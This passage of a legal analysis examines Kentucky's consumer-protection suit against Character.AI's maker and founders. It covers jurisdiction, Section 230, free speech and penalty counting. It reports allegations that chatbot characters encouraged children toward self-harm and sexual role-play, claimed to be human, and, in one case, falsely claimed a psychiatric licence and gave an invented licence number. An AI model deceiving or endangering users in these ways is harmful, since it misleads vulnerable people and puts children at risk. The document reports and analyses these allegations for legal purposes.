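The correct order of events helps Coleman more than the order he gives. If Shazeer and De Freitas asked to release the chatbot and executives refused on safety grounds, the two founders heard the objection in person. Coleman would still need testimony or Google's records to prove this, because the *Journal* relied on unnamed people. The phrase he attributes to Google, "too dangerous to release", is also harsher than saying that the chatbot failed to meet the company's standards. He counts the refusals to release Meena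 and LaMDA as two warnings, although Business Insider reported that LaMDA was a new name for the same project.

Shazeer's interviews support a narrower claim. In an April 2023 interview, he said he "would guess" that Google had weighed the risk of a launch against the potential gain, and that a startup could move faster. He presented Google's caution as a business calculation and did not mention Google refusing to launch over safety. Shazeer does not acknowledge a danger to children in the passages Coleman quotes from that interview and the January 2023 podcast.

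### What the LaMDA paper warned about

Both founders, with many others, co-wrote the paper on which Coleman relies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a model with up to 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 50 times as many as Meena. To make the model safer, the researchers paid people to label replies in 8,000 conversations according to a set of safety objectives. They used the labels to train a filter that scored several possible replies and removed the unsafe ones before the user saw any. The filter made the replies safer, but they remained less safe than those of human writers.

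Some of the limitations they listed resemble Coleman's allegations. They wrote that their tests tended to find common problems and miss rare, severe ones. Their safety measure did not capture slow harms, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. They also wrote that people treat human-like systems as social partners even when they know the systems are not human. The founders would find it hard to argue that nobody had thought of these risks before September 2022.

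Coleman says the founders launched without finishing work needed for "minimal safety objectives" that they had endorsed, which goes further than the paper does. Thoppilan and colleagues listed research they hoped to do but set no minimum standard for releasing a chatbot. They suggested that the level of safety a product needs might depend on its risks and benefits. The founders could argue that an entertainment app needed fewer safeguards than a search engine, though Coleman could answer that an app open to children needed more.

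The warning about manipulation was also narrower than Coleman implies. It concerned people misusing the technology to deceive others, while Coleman says the product itself could manipulate its users. The paper describes Google's model, not Character.AI's, so Coleman needs the company's records to show whether the founders built similar filters into their own product or chose not to.

He calls training on users' chats "participatory finetuning", but in the paper the term means involving the communities a model affects in collecting and selecting its training data.

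### When a founder is personally liable

A corporation is legally separate from the people who own and manage it, so it normally pays for its own violations. But an officer who personally takes part in wrongdoing is responsible for his own acts, even if he was acting for the company. The KCPA applies to individuals as well as businesses.

To use this rule for his deception claim, Coleman might show that Shazeer approved the Safety Center text knowing the filters were failing. Proof that Shazeer wrote the model's code would not be enough, because writing code does not mislead a parent. The code and other design decisions matter more to the unfairness claim, in which Coleman says that offering this product to children was itself unconscionable.

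Coleman alleges that each founder "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the company's practices, which would cover much more than direct participation. The Federal Trade Commission uses almost the same words in its consumer cases. In those cases, authority to control a deceptive practice can be enough for an injunction against an executive, but an order to pay money also requires some knowledge of the deception. Judge Shepherd would have to decide whether Kentucky law extends liability that far.

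Coleman also calls the defendants one another's "alter ego". If a company is its owner's alter ego, a court can ignore the legal separation between them and hold the owner responsible for everything the company did. Kentucky courts look for whether the owner dominates the company so completely that it has lost its separate existence, and whether treating it as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Owning most of the shares or making the important decisions is not enough.

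Coleman offers little to support this theory. Where he makes the allegation, he does not say that the founders mixed their money with the company's or ignored corporate formalities. The company had outside investors and its own staff, and it operated for two years after the founders left. Arguing that the founders participated directly is therefore more promising, although each man would then be liable only for what he did himself.

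### Kentucky's long-arm statute

A long-arm statute sets out when a state's courts can hear a case against someone from outside the state. Kentucky's statute used to list the kinds of conduct that qualified, such as doing business in Kentucky. A plaintiff had to show that the case fit the list and also met the requirements of the US Constitution. The Kentucky Court of Appeals (2025) explained that the old statute did not reach as far as the Constitution allowed.

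The legislature removed that limit in 2024. The Kentucky Legislature's *Personal jurisdiction of courts over nonresident*, in force since 15 July 2024, lets a court use any basis for jurisdiction that the state and federal constitutions permit. The list remains, but only as examples. One example covers people who design or market, outside Kentucky, products that cause injury in the state, if they also do business there or earn substantial revenue from goods or services used there.

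Coleman's lawyers cite subsection (2)(a), which used to introduce the whole list and now covers only "transacting any business". The citation may be out of date, but that should do little harm to his case because the general rule is now so broad. The parties could have a more serious dispute over which version applies, since nearly everything the founders did at Character.AI happened before the amendment. Coleman can answer that he sued after the amendment. Under the old version, he would have to fit each founder's own conduct into the list.

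### Is a nationwide launch aimed at Kentucky?

Even under the new statute, Coleman has to show that a Kentucky court's jurisdiction over the founders satisfies the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Courts in a person's home state can generally hear any claim against him, and both founders' home state is California. Kentucky courts can hear only claims connected to what the founders did in Kentucky or directed at it.

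The Kentucky Supreme Court applied this rule in an October 2025 gun case, *Robert Braun v. Bearman Industries, LLC* (Bisig, 2025). The court wrote that a defendant must have purposefully acted in the state or caused a consequence there, that the claim must arise from that conduct, and that the defendant's ties to Kentucky must be strong enough to make jurisdiction reasonable.

Bearman, a Utah manufacturer, had sold a pistol to a distributor in Texas, which sold it to a pawnshop in Lexington. Robert Braun later bought the pistol from another shop and said it fired with the safety on, injuring his hand. Kentucky merchants had listed at least 60 Bearman guns for sale on a single day, which was enough to show substantial revenue under the old statute but not to satisfy the Constitution. Bisig wrote that a manufacturer must intend to serve the Kentucky market, for example by advertising there,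 and that knowing a distributor will send guns to Kentucky is not enough.

Character Technologies has much stronger ties to Kentucky than Bearman had. It answers Kentuckians' messages and sells them subscriptions. In August 2023 it registered to do business in the state, with an agent in Frankfort to receive legal papers. Kentucky revoked the registration in October 2024 because the company had not filed an annual report, but the company had already shown that it meant to do business there.

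The company's ties to Kentucky don't automatically count as its founders' ties, because a court has to examine each defendant's own conduct. Coleman argues that the founders' decisions were "expressly aimed at a nationwide market that includes Kentucky". The phrase "expressly aimed" echoes *Calder v. Jones*, a 1984 US Supreme Court case about a *National Enquirer* article on a California actress. The court let her sue the Florida reporter and editor in California because they had aimed the article at her there. Coleman's lawyers describe no similar conduct aimed at Kentucky. The founders wrote code, raised money and gave interviews, and none of that concerned Kentucky more than any other state.

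If launching an app everywhere counted as aiming it at each state, its designers could be sued in all 50, and little would remain of the requirement that a defendant act purposefully toward the state. *Kentucky Supreme Court expands jurisdictional reach over out of state manufacturers*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, warns that companies with national distribution may face suits in Kentucky. But it gives Kentucky-specific agreements and marketing as examples of the evidence a plaintiff needs, and the public version of Coleman's January complaint alleges neither against the founders.

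His best reply is that the founders did more than sell a product. Bearman lost control of its guns when it sold them, but Character.AI is a continuing service, and the founders allegedly decided how it would treat Kentucky children every day for almost two years. This distinguishes them from a distant manufacturer, although the argument still depends on the company's dealings with Kentuckians.

The *Braun* decision also helps Coleman on procedure. The Kentucky Supreme Court sent the case back because Bearman had delayed answering questions about its business, and a plaintiff needs a fair chance to collect evidence before a judge dismisses a defendant. Coleman could ask whether either founder approved the 2023 registration, studied user numbers by state or paid for advertising in Kentucky. The founders could answer without giving up their objection, because Kentucky's rules let a defendant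 dispute jurisdiction and the facts at the same time.

### What the founders argued in Florida and Texas

The founders have already contested jurisdiction in the family cases. In Megan Garcia's case, they argued that neither Florida's long-arm statute nor due process allowed the court to exercise jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded both points, according to the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She argued instead that the founders were the company's alter egos, so the court's jurisdiction over the company extended to them.

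To succeed under Florida law, she had to show that the founders completely dominated the company, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose and caused injury by doing so. Her complaint never used the words "alter ego", and the founders said they had not realised she was relying on that theory. But she alleged that they had formed the company to get around Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company".

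On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that these allegations "conceivably could support" the theory. She kept the founders in the case for the time being, gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction, and allowed the founders to raise their objection again afterwards. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's case, said the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction". That overstated the result, because Conway had left the question open. The case settled in January 2026.

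The founders also objected that Garcia had not explained which facts supported which claims against whom. Conway found Garcia's complaint "not a model of clarity" but clear enough to answer. The founders also argued that Garcia had not alleged that they took part in or directed any negligence. Conway replied that her jurisdiction over them, if she had any, would depend on treating the company's acts as theirs.

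Coleman's lawyers use much of Garcia's wording about the founders and add the term "alter ego," which her complaint lacked. They also make the direct argument that she conceded in Florida. Her concession does not bind Kentucky, but it suggests her lawyers thought the argument was weak.

The founders made a similar objection in Texas. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) quoted Shazeer's argument that the families had alleged no facts connecting him to that state. He could make almost the same argument in Kentucky. No public report appears to describe a filing by either founder in Coleman's case, though one may exist. If Judge Shepherd dismissed them for lack of jurisdiction, he would not be deciding whether they had done anything wrong, and the case against the company could continue.

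### Why Google is not a defendant

Coleman's complaint does not explain why he left Google out. One likely reason is that its main claims concern what Character.AI's makers told consumers and how they treated children, and it does not quote any safety promise about the app from Google. Another likely reason is that Coleman portrays Google as the cautious company that refused to release the founders' chatbot, which would be harder to argue if he also accused Google of helping to launch a dangerous one.

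Garcia did sue Google, alleging that the founders first built Character.AI's underlying model there and that Google later supplied computing power the company could not do without. Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let her proceed on the theories that Google supplied a component of a defective product and that it knowingly helped the company cause harm, but did not decide whether her allegations were true. Both theories fit an injury claim better than they fit Kentucky's claims under the KCPA.

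In October 2026 a Google spokesman said Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products, Horwitz reported. Google could have sold computing power to Character Technologies without helping design its chatbots, so the two accounts disagree mainly about where the original model came from.

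## Do free speech law or Section 230 protect the company?

Character Technologies could raise two federal defences against Kentucky's state-law claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts also apply it to civil judgments. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly, and the First Amendment is a more serious obstacle for Kentucky. It threatens Coleman's claims about what the characters said more than his claims about what the company said.

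### Who wrote the words?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Someone defamed in a Facebook comment can therefore sue the commenter but usually not Facebook. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service that helps write something can lose its protection.

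Users write the comments on Facebook, whereas Character.AI's own model generates the replies a child receives. But users write many of the characters on Character.AI, and the child's messages also steer the conversation.

In paragraph 50 of the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General argues that the case concerns the company's own conduct in designing the product, offering it to children and misrepresenting its safety. He adds that the chats are the company's content too, because it controls the model's architecture, training and safety filters. His lawyers cite *Beyond Section 230*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, for the view that Section 230 probably does not cover AI-generated content.

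Coleman exaggerates when he says the company has "full control" over the model. Developers of language models do not choose each reply and often cannot predict it. But this barely helps the company, because protection under the act depends on who was responsible for creating the content, not on who foresaw it.

The company's best counter-argument relies on user-made characters. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky applied this test to a gossip website. The operator had chosen which anonymous posts to publish and added his own comments, but the court held him immune because he had not helped create the defamatory statements. Character Technologies could argue that when one user writes an abusive character and another steers the chat towards self-harm, the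 users supplied the harmful part.

However, the gossip website's operator did not write the posts, whereas the company's model writes every reply. For example, a Pennsylvania suit against the company, described by the law firm Dechert, concerns "Emilie", a user-created character who allegedly claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years. Asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she allegedly said yes and gave a false licence number. Her creator may well have made her a psychiatrist, but the model invented the number unless the creator also wrote it into her definition.

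Section 230 would help the company more with a character's public profile, which a user writes and the company only displays. If Coleman sought penalties just because the company had failed to take down a user's description of a pro-anorexia character, he would be treating the company as a publisher. He can avoid that by relying on the company's published statement that it did not allow content glorifying self-harm.

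### Has the company relied on Section 230?

The company apparently did not raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in Megan Garcia's case. Its motion to dismiss her suit did not explicitly cite the act, according to Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide*. In her order on the motion, Judge Anne Conway said the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the claim that Character.AI was not a product. It is unclear whether the company has raised Section 230 in its other cases.

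In October 2025, Swift (2025) wrote in *Character.AI litigation in US spotlights questions about AI, Section 230* that chatbot cases could force courts and lawmakers to decide whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies. Six months later, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reported that judges in the early generative AI cases had mostly applied ordinary injury and defamation law without discussing Section 230.

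The company may have had a tactical reason to leave out Section 230. It would have to argue that the chatbots' words came from someone else, which conflicts with claiming a right to speak based on the words being, in some sense, its own expression. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed out that the defendants could avoid choosing between these arguments by relying on their users' right to receive the words.

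In paragraph 50 of the complaint, Coleman calls the chats the defendants' "own language outputs". That is a good answer to Section 230, but it also makes it easier for the company to argue that the chats are its own speech.

### The free speech argument in Garcia's case

The company argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Speech is fully protected unless it falls into an exception such as incitement or obscenity, and the company said the chats did not, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The company also cited many cases in which judges had dismissed claims that a film, song or game led a young person to suicide or violence. It wrote that "the medium makes no difference," according to Courthouse News.

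Two of the older cases came from Kentucky. In 1989 a federal judge there ruled against a mother who blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide, holding that the First Amendment protected the game's publications. The parents of three girls shot dead at a school near Paducah sued the makers of video games, films and websites that the killer had used, and a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 2002. The company could cite both cases in Frankfort. But both were injury claims that blamed the content itself, and neither depended on a promise that the product was safe for children.

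The company's other argument was that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive speech "regardless of its source", as it wrote in a brief quoted by the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. This is a clever argument for a chatbot company because it does not depend on finding a human speaker, since readers can get ideas from a text whether or not anyone meant to express them.

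### What Judge Conway decided

On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted part of this argument. Judge Conway held that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who were barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the model's output was speech, and "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that it was.

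Conway's main complaint was that the company relied on analogies without developing them. It compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which involve protected speech, but she wanted to know how they were similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and she thought the defendants had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model also communicated ideas.

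Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out a human choice about expression. She was less sure about a company that lets an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them, because perhaps no human has then chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second example.

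Some accounts made the ruling sound more final than it was. Courthouse News reported that Conway had said language models "are not speech". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately reported that she had declined to rule on the question. She could have returned to it after seeing evidence, but Garcia settled in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed the order, and it does not bind a Kentucky judge.

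### The criticism of the ruling

Free speech groups criticized the order within weeks. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory" and argued that people's use of AI to create expression deserves the same protection as their use of any other tool. NetChoice, a technology industry group, also supported the appeal, warning that legal uncertainty would discourage investment.

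The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief arguing that a chatbot's output can reflect the choices of both its developers and its users, and that without constitutional protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That is a good reason not to deny First Amendment protection to all chatbot output. Conway had not ruled that all of it was unprotected, but her reasoning left that possible.

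Goldman wrote more bluntly that strings of words are speech by definition and that the real uncertainty is who the speaker is. He also noted that Barrett was writing only for herself, so her remarks are not binding law. On the other side, a University of Colorado law clinic, TLPC, urged Conway before the ruling not to dismiss the case.

The critics are probably right that a conversation in ordinary English is speech, at least from the reader's side. But this would not end Kentucky's case, because the Constitution allows some limits on speech, especially speech to children. States can restrict children's access to sexual material that adults have a right to see. They have much less power over violent material, because the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011. Coleman therefore has a stronger case against sexual role-play than against violent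 stories.

Encouraging a particular person to commit suicide is also different from publishing a book about suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. Coleman could argue that a character's private messages to a suicidal child are more like Carter's messages than like a novel. The company could reply that Carter knew what she was doing, while a language model has no such intent and no employee saw the messages.

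### Other rulings on chatbot output

Two defamation cases suggest how judges treat false statements by chatbots. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* two days before Conway's order. Quinn Emanuel explained that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors counted against a finding of negligence.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly made about him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion under ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions for later.

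Neither case settles whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Both show that a judge can treat the output as a statement, as critics of Conway's order want, and still consider holding its maker liable. *Walters* also gives Character Technologies some support for relying on its notices that characters are not real, but it doesn't help the company against the claim that it misdescribed its own product.

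A closer test may come from a Florida suit in which a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, saying the company could not have known of the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

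### Why false marketing is easier to attack

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, which is roughly advertising and other statements meant to sell something. A film distributor has a right to show a violent film to adults but no right to advertise it as suitable for small children. Even if every chat is protected speech, Coleman could still claim that the company's Safety Center page misled parents. The page would be the violation, and the chats would be his evidence that it was false. The company wrote the page, so Section 230 would not protect it here either.

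This argument works better for some statements than for others. The Safety Center addressed the company's own users, so it looks commercial. Shazeer's podcast remark that the product would help lonely or depressed people was part of a general conversation about technology, and the company could call it opinion. Coleman also complains about characters that say they are human or pose as therapists. Garcia made a similar claim, and Goldman objected that such lines are part of the product's content, not marketing.

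A duty to warn raises a different issue, because enforcing it compels the company to speak. But the Supreme Court gives governments more freedom to require plain factual disclosures about a product than to compel other speech. Requiring a notice that chatbots may produce sexual messages would be easier to defend than requiring the company to declare its product dangerous.

The unfairness claim is the most vulnerable part of Count I. Coleman says offering children this product at all was unconscionable, and much of what he objects to is what the characters wrote. In Garcia's case, Conway let the product liability claims continue only insofar as they concerned design defects such as the lack of age checks, not "ideas or expressions within the app". Coleman could use the same distinction to defend his complaints about birth-date sign-up and weak parental tools.

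Goldman considers the distinction "illusory", since nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app does. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The court thought "addictive" was mostly another word for engaging, and held that speech remains protected even when it is effective. That reasoning seriously threatens the allegation that Character.AI's characters were too good at winning children's affection. It threatens the allegation about age checks less, because a company can check ages without changing what its characters say to adults.

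Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, though he added "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, so his argument no longer holds for every kind of site, though the court did not consider chatbots.

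Counts II to IV concern what the company did with children's messages. Neither defence has much bearing on them.

### The TikTok ruling in Kentucky

The closest Kentucky precedent is Coleman's lawsuit against TikTok. He sued in October 2024, alleging that the company had designed its video app to be addictive and misled the public about its safety. On 20 February 2026 the Scott Circuit Court refused to dismiss the suit. At that stage Judge Kathryn Gabhart had to assume that Coleman's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether TikTok had done anything wrong.

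**Jurisdiction.** Gabhart held that TikTok had deliberately done business in Kentucky. It allegedly had contracts with hundreds of thousands of residents, collected their locations and sold advertising aimed at particular Kentucky counties. Character Technologies also has many Kentucky users and sells them subscriptions, but Coleman does not allege that it aimed advertising at particular counties. The ruling should still help him against the company. It helps much less against the two founders, because the TikTok case was about a company's dealings with its users.

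TikTok lost its Section 230 argument because Coleman based his claims on TikTok's own design and statements. He objected to endless scrolling, automatic playback and push notifications, and said expressly that he was not seeking to hold TikTok liable for the content of users' videos. Gabhart found support in similar rulings from several other states, including a November 2025 decision by Nevada's highest court, which she treated as persuasive but not binding. Two days before her order, a California judge tentatively rejected the same defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

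A weak spot in her reasoning is that she cited *Barnes v. Yahoo*, a 2009 federal appeals decision, for the rule that Section 230 does not bar negligent design claims. *Barnes* was about fake profiles that a woman's former boyfriend had posted, and a Yahoo employee's alleged promise to remove them. A better authority is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. *Barnes* could still help Coleman, because the court held that Section 230 barred the woman's claim that Yahoo had negligently failed to remove the profiles, but not her claim based on the promise. Coleman also relies on what a company told the public it would do.

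TikTok's First Amendment defense relied on *Moody*, which concerned state laws limiting how platforms moderate posts. Gabhart replied that Coleman was challenging TikTok's business practices, not trying to make it publish or remove anything, and that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. She accepted that choosing videos by algorithm can be expression, and said the evidence might later show that the claims intruded on TikTok's editorial choices.

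Gabhart found the unfairness claim under the KCPA sufficient because Coleman had alleged substantial injury to consumers and that no benefits outweighed it. He makes no such allegation about benefits in Count I against Character Technologies, so he may need to amend it. On deception, she noted that he had identified particular statements by executives, explained why they were misleading, and cited internal documents to show that TikTok knew. She also declined to apply the stricter rules for pleading fraud, which helps Coleman against Character Technologies because he gives no source for some statements he attributes to its executives.

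The order does not bind Judge Shepherd. Scott and Franklin circuit courts are on the same level, and Kentucky trial judges have to follow the state's appeals courts, not each other. TikTok could not ordinarily appeal right away, because a refusal to dismiss does not end a case. It could have asked the Kentucky Court of Appeals for a writ, an exceptional order to a lower court, but whether it did is unconfirmed.

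### How a chatbot differs from a video feed

Kentucky has a stronger Section 230 argument against Character.AI than against TikTok, because Character.AI's model writes the replies, while TikTok's users make the videos and the app chooses which to show. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects that choice. Quinn Emanuel contrasted a 2024 federal appeals decision, which held that TikTok's recommendations to a child could count as its own product, with a 2025 New York decision that treated recommendation algorithms as protected editorial work. Coleman could accept the New York view and still argue that Character.AI created the content.

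The difference favours the company on the First Amendment. Coleman could attack TikTok's endless scrolling without mentioning any videos, but his main complaint about Character.AI is that its characters encouraged self-harm and talked to children about sex, so he has to quote the chats to describe the harm. Character Technologies can therefore argue that he is punishing it for words, an argument that Gabhart did not have to consider in that form.

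### Why Coleman disclaims every federal claim

In paragraphs 47 to 49, Coleman disclaims federal claims and remedies to keep the case from being removed to federal court. Another common ground for removal is that the two sides are citizens of different states, but it generally does not apply when a state is the plaintiff, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

A federal defence is not enough to remove the case to federal court. Coleman writes at the end of paragraph 50 that even a valid Section 230 defence would not give a federal court jurisdiction. Judge Shepherd can decide both federal defences, and the US Supreme Court could eventually review his reading of federal law. If the case stays in Frankfort, Coleman must therefore still contend with the First Amendment, but Kentucky judges, who know the KCPA and must read it broadly, would decide the state-law questions.

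Coleman says that his claims do not depend on interpreting federal law, and that he mentions federal statutes only as evidence of the standards a company should meet. That position is weakest on children's privacy, because the KCDPA's rule for young children's data, on which Count III relies, refers to COPPA, a federal act. The company could argue that a court must interpret COPPA to decide that count. Federal courts accept such arguments only when the federal issue is important to the federal system as a whole, so this one would be difficult to win.

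With the disclaimer, Coleman also gave up a claim under COPPA, which lets state attorneys general sue in federal court on behalf of their residents. Unlike the KCDPA, that privacy law covers the years before 2026.

### Federal efforts to limit state AI laws

Washington's attempts to restrict state regulation of AI have little direct effect on this suit. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but the order also called for national legislation that would leave state child safety laws alone. *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the federal government was still trying to limit state action in favour of a national standard.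 An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and the KCPA is a general law that Kentucky has also used against a career college. A future act of Congress could still affect suits like Coleman's if it barred states from applying general laws to AI products.

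## What penalties and court orders could Kentucky win?

A complaint ends with a prayer for relief, the list of things the plaintiff wants from the court. The Kentucky Attorney General asks Judge Shepherd to:

- declare that the defendants wilfully broke the KCPA, violated Kentucky's common law (the law that judges develop through their decisions) and enriched themselves unjustly
- permanently forbid them from future deceptive or unfair practices in creating, designing, promoting and distributing Character.AI in Kentucky
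- permanently forbid them from continuing any conduct that violates the KCPA
- impose civil penalties of $2,000 for each wilful violation of that act
- order disgorgement, meaning that they give up "all of Defendants' ill-gotten gains"
- award the state its costs and attorneys' fees
- add interest for the period before judgment, as far as the law permits
- hold a jury trial on every issue that a jury can decide.

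In two catch-all items, the state asks for any other relief the court considers just. Nothing on the list would compensate a child or a family. *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* (Nava, 2026) reports that the state wants "monetary damages", but damages are compensation for a loss.

The declaration would not by itself require the defendants to pay anything. Penalties depend on a finding that they acted wilfully. A jury might decide disputed facts, such as what the company knew, while judges normally decide whether to order injunctions and disgorgement.

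It is uncertain whether Kentucky could recover its attorneys' fees. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers unless a statute or contract provides otherwise, and the KCPA's penalty section does not mention fees. But the enforcement section of the privacy law, the KCDPA, allows the attorney general to recover attorney's fees in a case brought under that act, so Coleman would have a firmer claim to some of his fees if Count III survived.

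Interest would probably add little. Kentucky courts award it most readily on sums that were fixed before the lawsuit, such as an unpaid bill, but the amount of a civil penalty is unknown until a court sets it.

### What counts as one violation?

Coleman asks for $2,000 per violation as if the amount were fixed, but it was only the maximum under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *367.990 Penalties* (2025), the version in force when he sued. The section also did not define a violation. The violation counts in this table are invented, but they show how much the possible penalty depends on how a violation is defined.

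| What counts as one violation | Invented number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 10 | $20,000 |
| Each day a statement stays online | 500 | $1 million |
| Each affected account | 10,000 | $20 million |

Kentucky judges faced this problem in the case of American National University, the career college that advertised a misleading employment rate. The attorney general at the time counted all 1,366 days the rate stayed online and sought about $2.7 million, or $2,000 a day, according to the Lexington Herald Leader's *College accused of misleading students is ordered to pay Kentucky $22,960*. Judge Thomas Travis accepted the daily count but charged only $20 a day, 1% of the maximum. He also left out the months when he thought the violation was not wilful, which left 1,148 days and a penalty of $22,960.

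The Kentucky Court of Appeals threw out even that sum in 2019. The legislature had written daily penalties into other laws and into another part of the same section, but not into the part the attorney general was using. The court held that each violation requires a separate act or decision by the defendant. Running a deceptive newspaper advertisement five times takes five decisions, but leaving a web page unchanged takes no new decision.

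The judges borrowed a rule from defamation law. Posting a statement online counts as one violation, and each later edit counts as another if it adds or changes substantive material related to that statement. The attorney general had alleged hundreds of changes to the relevant part of the college's website, so the judges told Travis to count the ones that qualified as violations and set a penalty for each.

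Under this rule, the six safety statements on Coleman's list would bring in at most $12,000, even if all were wilful violations. Related edits to the Safety Center page would add to that, and the company's web records should show how many there were.

He might get a higher count from his unfairness claims. He could argue that every subscription the company sold to a child, or every harmful reply its model sent, was a new act. The company would answer that no employee decided to send any particular reply. That objection is reasonable, but the company's system writes and delivers each reply anew, unlike a web page that is left unchanged.

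American National paid far more in a separate dispute, in which the Franklin Circuit Court sanctioned it $147,000, according to NKyTribune's *Attorney General wins final appeal against American National University*. The Kentucky Court of Appeals noted that the lower court used KRS 367.290, which deals with businesses that resist the attorney general's demands for information. Character Technologies gave Coleman documents before he sued, so it has less reason to fear such a sanction.

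### The new rule for counting

The legislature changed the rule while Coleman's case was pending. Since 27 April 2026, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *367.990 Penalties* has made an unlawful practice a separate violation for each consumer it reaches and for each transaction. Different practices also count separately, even if they affect the same consumer. For example, if a company used three deceptive practices on each of 1,000 people, the state could claim 3,000 violations and up to $6 million.

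If Coleman cannot connect a continuing practice to a specific person or transaction, the practice now counts as one violation for each day it lasts. The appeal judges rejected a similar method of counting in 2019.

The change became law through House Bill 869, according to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *General Assembly Action* (2026). The Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 198* (2026) had contained almost the same text, but it did not become law after reaching a conference committee on 1 April. That bill would have put the new penalties into effect immediately, citing deterrence as "a primary purpose" of the KCPA.

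The new rule could greatly increase the amount at stake. If each of the estimated 28,000 Kentucky accounts with a declared age under 18 belonged to a different child, and the company wilfully wronged all of them, the maximum penalty at $2,000 per child would be $56 million. At the 1% rate that Travis used, the penalty would be $560,000.

The judge or jury may consider how badly the conduct hurt consumers, how long it lasted, how much the defendant gained, and whether the defendant had broken the act before. They may also consider the defendant's ability to pay, which is likely to help the bankrupt company more than its founders.

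Coleman may not be able to use the new rule, because nearly everything he alleges happened before April 2026 and the new text does not expressly cover earlier conduct. He could argue that it only clarifies what "violation" always meant, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2019 decision. He has a better argument for any practice that continued after 27 April, though by then the company said it had closed open-ended chat to minors.

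Neither version has a higher penalty for deceiving children, though the maximum rises to $10,000 when the target is 60 or older and the defendant should have known that the person was especially vulnerable. Coleman's complaint does not seek the KCDPA's separate penalties of up to $7,500.

### Unjust enrichment

Count V is a common-law claim for unjust enrichment. Kentucky courts generally require the plaintiff to show that it gave the defendant a benefit at its own expense, that the defendant knowingly accepted the benefit, and that keeping it without paying would be unfair.

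Coleman says Kentucky users gave the company their subscription fees, their personal data and "a monetizable audience". The fees are plainly a benefit, and the data was useful too if the company trained its model on it. An audience is a less obvious benefit, since free users use the company's computing power and may never pay for anything.

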